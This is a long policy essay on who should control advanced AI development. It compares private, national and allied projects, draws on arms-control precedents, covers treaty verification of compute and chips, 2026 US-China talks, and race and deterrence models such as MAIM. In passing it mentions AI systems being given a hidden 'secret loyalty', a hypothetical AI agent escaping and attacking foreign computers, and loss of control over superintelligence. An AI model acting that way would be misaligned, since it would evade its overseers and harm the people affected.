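A government that answers to voters has a better claim to decide for a whole country than a company that answers to shareholders. This is a strong argument for the US government controlling an American company, but it is less convincing to the rest of the world. Bostrom notes that a US government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence.

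Bostrom compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score about 0.96. The difference is small, and the comparison treats a share in a company as equal to a share in a democracy. An Indian farmer who cannot afford shares would have no direct influence under either model, although Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor.

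#### Safety rules inside the project

Congress could also build new checks into a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but describes how to make one safer:

- A board of technical experts would have legal power to reject major decisions, especially the training of new models.
- Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.
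- Before each new stage, the developers would have to make a positive case that going ahead was safe.
- An employee who disagreed could raise the matter through a stand-in and remain anonymous, and officials would have to resolve it.

She also suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

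If a government project had a board that could stop the training of a new model, there would be more time to correct mistakes than under most current powers over companies, which concern finished products. But Congress could give a similar board power over private companies. Ownership lets a government give orders to its own staff without first winning a lawsuit, but the government can also withdraw those orders.

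Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan with safeguards robust enough to bind a single project once it became enormously powerful. Competition for customers forces companies to keep offering decent access to their models, whereas a single project would have to do so only as long as its rules required it. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which supports a national project, warns that "traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this." It calls for strong oversight but also argues that the project should move fast because China may be close behind.

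### Ownership and the number of projects

Premise 5 combines two changes that need not happen together. The government could take over AI development and keep several competing teams, or it could leave development in private hands and license only one company. The US government, for example, founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos in designing nuclear weapons. Two government laboratories can criticise each other's work, but their shared employer can silence both.

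Hadshar and Davidson focus mainly on the number of projects. In their view, merging the Western projects would remove the competitors best able to expose wrongdoing and bring the remaining project closer to the government. A small group could then more easily keep the best AI for itself or give it a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve particular people. They think this would increase the risk of a coup. They tentatively conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain and warn against being confident that it would be good.

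Belfield reaches a similar view of misuse by comparing a private project, a national project and a project led by the United States with its allies on seven qualities. He ranks the national project first for security but last for protection against misuse. He ranks the private project last for safety, partly because some of the harm companies cause falls on others. The allied project ranks first on five of the seven qualities and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that a project can have fewer checks on its power and still take more care with its models.

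Premise 5 is therefore stronger as a claim about checks on AI development than as a claim about how careful the developer is. If a government takes over AI development, the outside regulator and the company's veto disappear, and staff and journalists find it harder to expose problems. What replaces these checks depends on laws that nobody has passed yet. The loss is smaller where several companies compete, because each company's veto was already weak. A government that used its control to end the domestic race could be more careful than the companies it replaced, though a close race with China would give it little reason to be.

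### Could other governments supply the missing check?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the January 2026 note behind premise 5, nevertheless leans towards a government-led project. It considers what might happen after an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that the leading project gains an overwhelming advantage. That project could become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. A private company is the least likely developer to reach this position, because its own government starts out much stronger and can seize the company.

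Forethought's note favors a government-led project over private development, provided the project is planned in advance and several democratic governments share control of it. Forethought argues that the government would probably step in anyway, perhaps in a hurry and without involving its allies. If it didn't, the world might end up under a chief executive or a few large shareholders. Forethought also argues that corporate governance was never designed to control political power, whereas democratic government has at least been tried. It explicitly limits this preference to the world-government scenario and does not offer it as an all-things-considered view.

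Forethought and Bostrom disagree about whether the government should be able to seize an AI company. Bostrom wants to make seizure difficult so that investors and foreign countries can trust the company. Forethought treats the threat of seizure as the main reason a company could not take over the world. Protection against seizure strong enough to reassure every foreign investor might leave the host government unable to stop a company that had become dangerous.

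Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a possible project with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

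The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that no country could take a complete copy. These measures would give the allies a veto that did not depend entirely on American goodwill, although American troops could block it by reaching the switches before the allies used them.

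In effect, the proposal replaces the company's veto with one held by US allies. The allies would probably judge more independently than a company that relied on US government contracts, but they rely on the US for military protection. The note's list of major decisions leaves out training the next model, the decision that matters most for correction time. However, the list may be incomplete, and the kill switches could stop a training run anyway.

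The author tentatively favors an international project over the other feasible options, but worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. The United States would have to accept foreign limits on its most important technology. China could join but would not be a founder, so it might well continue its own project.

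## Can treaties restrain states that compete in AI?

An AI project that the United States shared with its allies would still leave China free to race. Slowing both countries would require an agreement between them, and nobody could force either one to keep it. Such a treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party complies because the others do and because it would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

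For that to work, a country has to notice its rival's cheating in time and then respond. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size, and one of them secretly starts a large training run. If the other notices after two months and needs three more to restart its own programme, the cheat gains a five-month lead. If it notices only after ten months, the lead is thirteen months, which is much more tempting. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

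A government that expects its rival not to act on violations may cheat on a treaty even if it thinks the rival will find out. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complains that Washington "typically is loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

### Why an honest country might refuse inspectors

Rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could often save them a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

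In their model, one state may secretly try to build a weapon while another watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and *G* is what the cheat gains by having the weapon instead of being without both weapon and deal. Leaving out a small discount for the future, a deal can hold if:

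[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the weapon appears or if the other state detects the attempt. The right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 1, *S* is 20 and *G* is 100. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 39%. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the chance of detection has to be at least 94%. Faster AI development would likewise raise the chance of detection that an AI treaty needs to hold.

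Inspectors who visit a missile factory to check for cheating may also learn how good the missiles are and how best to bomb the factory. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. Without it, some deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting the weapon. But suppose the watching state needs a 94% chance of detecting cheating, and any inspections that give it more than a 70% chance also reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then no level of inspection suits both sides, even if neither wants to cheat.

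Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have helped his enemies find him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

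Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections of its other forces partly because they would have shown France how weak Britain was.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and a government that dislikes limits can always cite security as an excuse. But they do explain why a state that refuses inspectors isn't necessarily cheating.

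AI looks like a hard case for arms control. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is most difficult when outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when both the armed forces and the economy use it widely. The same data centre can serve a hospital and an air force, and an inspector checking which work is military might see the weights of both users' models. A treaty could also weaken a country's ability to respond to cheating, because a country that had dismissed its AI researchers and converted its data centres would need longer to catch up than if it had never signed.

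### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official guardians, along with the United States and Britain, and it cheated on a huge scale. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it.

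Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then it had been running for about fifteen years. Governments later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would put defence and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats, which is very close to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

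A bare promise to limit AI would probably fare no better if either country expected to gain from breaking it. Large data centres are harder to hide than germ laboratories, but AI research may be just as easy to hide. Pasechnik's defection suggests that an AI treaty should make it safe and attractive for insiders to report violations.

The United States gave up its biological weapons without inspectors forcing it to. President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. A government might hold back from building very powerful AI for similar reasons if it came to see the technology as useless or uncontrollable.

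### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the rest promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which looks for precedents for an AI treaty.

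President Kennedy warned in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, although American promises to defend countries such as Germany and Japan probably helped a lot too.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, their samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspicious sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It then suspended its withdrawal and, in 1994, agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. It expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.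 The Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, but North Korea has since tested five more bombs.

Inspectors raised the alarm fourteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test, but the response failed because no government wanted a war with a country whose artillery could hit Seoul. Inspectors might give much less warning under an AI treaty, because a country that already has the data centres could start a banned training run within days of expelling the inspectors.

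IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared activity in countries that accept it. An AI treaty that covered only registered data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a better model for keeping advanced AI from other countries than for restraining the United States and China. It limits the spread of nuclear weapons but has done little to stop the five recognised nuclear powers from improving theirs.

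### From the INF Treaty to New START

American and Russian nuclear treaties are a closer parallel, because each side accepted limits on its own weapons. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The inspections nearly prevented the deal. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one production site, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Inspectors of AI data centres would need a similar device that detects forbidden training without copying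 the model.

Those inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. After five years of argument the United States left the treaty, which freed both countries to build such missiles.

The START I treaty of 1991, which took nine years of intermittent negotiation, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each on 1,600 missiles and bombers. New START, in force from 2011, cut the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the Biden administration and Russia extended the treaty by five years without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to new negotiations, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its part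 in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

New START, the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead.

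These treaties show that bitter rivals can accept deep cuts and let each other's officers inspect their missile bases. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, partly because the Cold War ended. But the limits lasted only as long as both governments wanted them, and inspections stopped well before the last treaty expired.

The two sides also had so many weapons that a few dozen hidden missiles would have made little difference. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. If a single AI system could give its owner a decisive advantage, an AI treaty would need monitoring as strict as a total ban.

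In a later book, Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to agree when political change at home, such as a new leader, makes the future uncertain. The INF Treaty fits this argument, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. A change of leader in Washington or Beijing might do more to bring about an AI treaty than any advance in inspection technology.

### What an AI treaty would limit

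Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty.

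The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetical steps a computer performs. It sets these limits:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
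- For further training of models that predate the treaty, the ban starts at 10²³.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models that companies had already built by 2025. The authors would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

A limit on computing power alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve what currently takes 243 times as much computing. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. This ban is probably its most controversial part, because governments would have to police ideas as well as equipment.

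Companies could keep using their existing models. The authors thought this fairly safe because, in August 2025, models did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That assumption no longer holds if, as Hashim and colleagues mentioned, AI has dramatically accelerated development at Anthropic. A treaty might now have to cover what companies do with finished models, which the authors concede would require more intrusive checks.

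A treaty could require much less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and deal with any unmanageable risk before they deploy it widely. Such a rule would protect time to correct problems without stopping development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt frontier AI together, and decide later whether to use it. Countries that disagree about the danger could still agree to build the switch.

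#### An "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI"

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would help countries share the benefits of AI and check that their governments regulated frontier developers properly. It would start with joint testing of models and later audit data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

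This gives countries a reason to join, and the chip industry is unusually easy to control. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the threat works best on countries that have to import chips. It would hardly restrain the United States, whose companies design most chips, and would restrain China less as Chinese factories improved.

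Other countries matter, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. A chip agreement could help the two countries extend a pause, even if it could not make them start one.

### How would anyone check?

Under the MIRI draft, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared data centres. (The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Each country would keep a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, update it every 90 days, and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Inspectors would watch the declared sites continuously and could make up to 20 surprise visits a year to suspicious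 sites in any one country.

Finding chips that a government has hidden is harder. The table combines Scher and colleagues' views on detection with speeds scaled up in proportion from the one they assume for 16 chips. Real clusters would be somewhat slower. The last column uses 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which Belfield says governments had begun to want extra scrutiny of frontier models.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Could others find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
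|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Allowed without registration | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Perhaps, with difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes, they are hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government with 1,000 hidden chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in under two weeks, quite possibly before anyone noticed, but it would need about three years to reach 10²⁶. The strict limit is therefore mainly a way to gain time, and that time shrinks if secret research makes training more efficient.

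Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate the largest data centres within days or weeks. Their methods for finding smaller ones rely heavily on sales records, police powers and interviews within each country. These methods work against a company that hides chips from its government, but not when the government itself is hiding chips from a rival. They acknowledge this problem and propose using spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to address it.

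Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent ways to find out:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
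| Power meters and other sensors | Analysts rerun samples of the declared work and check that it accounts for all the computing | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
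| Intelligence agencies | Each country spies on the other | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The last three could start fairly soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and think adding them to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, inspectors would have to stay in the data centres or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

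Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft requires much finer detection, since a project with 1,000 chips could exceed its main limit in days. A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would be much easier to verify.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Chatham House, a British think tank, says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. A device that reported only whether a training run was legal might answer the Chinese objection, but it would not give the United States a reason to prefer a treaty to domestic regulation.

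### What would follow a breach?

Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The case would then go to an Executive Council, which could order extra monitoring, demand that the country give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either could block a surprise inspection of its own data centres, much as the United States blocked action over Nicaragua in the Security Council.

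The draft partly compensates for this by giving both countries all the inspection data, so that each can reach its own verdict. A country with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence could then act without the council's approval. It would normally try sanctions first, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the data centres. The other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own soil, so between those two countries this part of the treaty would work by deterrence.

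A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters first. Nobody could make a superpower do this peacefully. The paper mentions stronger alternatives, including chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, much like the data centres in Bostrom's plan. To break out, a country would then need to replace its chips or bypass their locks, which would give the others more time to respond.

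### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to nothing that limits either country's AI development. Their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The summit did produce the incident channel and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI.

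US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Even so, the channel could be useful. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

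The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of their talks differ. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account stressed that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

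Something similar had happened after their Beijing summit in May. The White House said the two leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Verification can hardly begin until both governments publish the same commitment.

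On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

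Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had already supported an international AI body like the IAEA in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). A year is very short for a binding treaty, though it might be enough for a weak one. Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus tends to produce agreements that require little of anyone.

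Chatham House thinks serious international rules may come only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Baker and colleagues also expect that a disaster or a near miss could make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. But governments can't invent tamper-proof chips in a few weeks. If they want to verify a treaty after a crisis, they need to pay for the research and test the equipment beforehand.

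## Can deterrence or self-interest restrain states without a treaty?

Even without an AI treaty, the United States and China might each hold back. A government might decide that racing is too dangerous for its own country, or it might expect a rival to sabotage its project. Neither reason requires a higher authority, but both depend heavily on what each government believes about the other.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

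People who think an AI race is inevitable often have the *prisoner's dilemma* in mind, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both sides therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is instead a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

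The table shows one state's payoffs in each game. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma are invented.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 4 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 5 | 2 |
| Both states race | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 5 from racing alone and 4 from mutual restraint, so each state is tempted to cheat on any agreement. In the trust dilemma, it gets 2 from racing alone and 10 from mutual restraint, so neither state wants to cheat as long as it expects the other to hold back. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stopped while the other kept racing would drop from 1 to 0.

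With these trust dilemma payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that monitoring "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible. But these payoffs are only illustrative. If the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same.

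Katzke and Futerman justify the low payoff for racing alone by starting from the assumptions of race advocates, who believe that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to end badly. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower could also defeat its owners if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

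The last of these dangers should worry citizens more than it worries a leader who expects to be one of those few people. The danger of attack depends on whether a rival could and would strike, which is the main question about deterrence. Loss of control is therefore the danger most likely, by itself, to persuade a government to hold back, but governments disagree about how likely such a loss is.

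Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government that cares about survival still races. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing then looks safer. But the example assumes that American restraint wouldn't affect China's decision. If it led China to hold back too, and the chance of China building superintelligence fell below 10%, the same government would prefer to wait.

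### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when self-interest favours a moratorium. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins.

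A state whose rival pauses should pause too if:

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *L* − 1

Here *L* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. *B*, the speed it gains by racing, equals 0.15 ÷ *σ*, where *σ* measures uncertainty. If the rival races, the state needs a stronger reason to pause, so 0.85*W* replaces *W* and (eᴮ − 1) replaces (1 − e⁻ᴮ).

The formulas give these thresholds for *C*. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

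| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable from | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome from |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched states, winner takes all (*W* = 1), *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| One state has an 88% chance of winning | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In the first row, where a safe defeat is worth 0, a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states face a trust dilemma, and below 1.6 they both race. The last row also has a range of *C*, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which the leading state pauses whatever its rival does and the trailing state races to catch up.

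A government that considers defeat as bad as human extinction has a *C* of 0 and will race, even though 1.6 looks like a low threshold when the catastrophe is extinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control over AI for similar reasons. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he puts the winner's advantage close to 1.

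The 15% is also open to dispute. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction in these surveys was often around 5%, but many respondents gave higher odds for catastrophes in general. A government that trusts its own engineers will use a lower figure, which makes a mutual pause harder to reach, as the fourth row shows.

A bigger problem is that the model's "pause" isn't much like a moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, but safely. The model therefore describes a choice between careful and careless development better than a choice about whether to build superintelligence at all. It also has only two states and one round, and its authors expect that adding states would make a pause less likely.

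They argue that governments are growing more worried about losing control, which would raise *C*. Their evidence includes the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order of the same year. Trump has since revoked that order, and even a government that worries about catastrophe can worry more about China.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

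A state might hold back from racing if it expected a rival to wreck its AI project. In a paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which any attacker can expect devastating retaliation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

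Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state bidding for dominance must already expect sabotage, because its rivals have a reason to stop it. If the state builds superintelligence and controls it, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The threat could escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and in the worst case extend to targets unrelated to AI.

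MAIM is partly a prediction and partly advice. As Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, summarises the prediction, countries will use force to prevent rivals from racing to superintelligence. The advice is about how to keep this from turning into a wider war:

- Each side should know which actions would provoke which responses, so that it doesn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.
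- Governments should put large data centres far from cities.
- They should not try to make those data centres invulnerable.
- They should let rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps through inspections.
- They should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats may not deter.

The advice against fortification follows a nuclear precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar "formal understandings" for data centres. They say MAIM can arise without long negotiations, but its safer versions would need some of the agreement and inspection that make AI treaties difficult.

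The nuclear comparison is limited because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the closer parallel is American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that MAIM works even if a state never learns who sabotaged its project, because the expectation of failure is enough to discourage it from trying. They want MAIM to last only some years, until states can build a more verifiable system.

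Iran had no nuclear weapons, which makes that parallel less encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### How likely must sabotage be?

Suppose two states face the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, and sabotage cuts a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 0 with probability *s*. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *s*) on average. If one state holds back, the other does better by holding back too only if this is less than 4, the payoff from mutual restraint, so *s* must exceed 0.2.

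If the rival has a 0.5 chance of detecting the project and a 0.3 chance of disabling it once detected, *s* is 0.15. That is too low to deter racing, since the payoff from racing alone is still 4.25. Raising the chance of detection to 0.7 makes *s* 0.21 and reduces the payoff to 3.95, so better spying would be enough to deter it. This assumes that the rival always acts on what it finds. If it acted only half the time, *s* would be only about 0.1.

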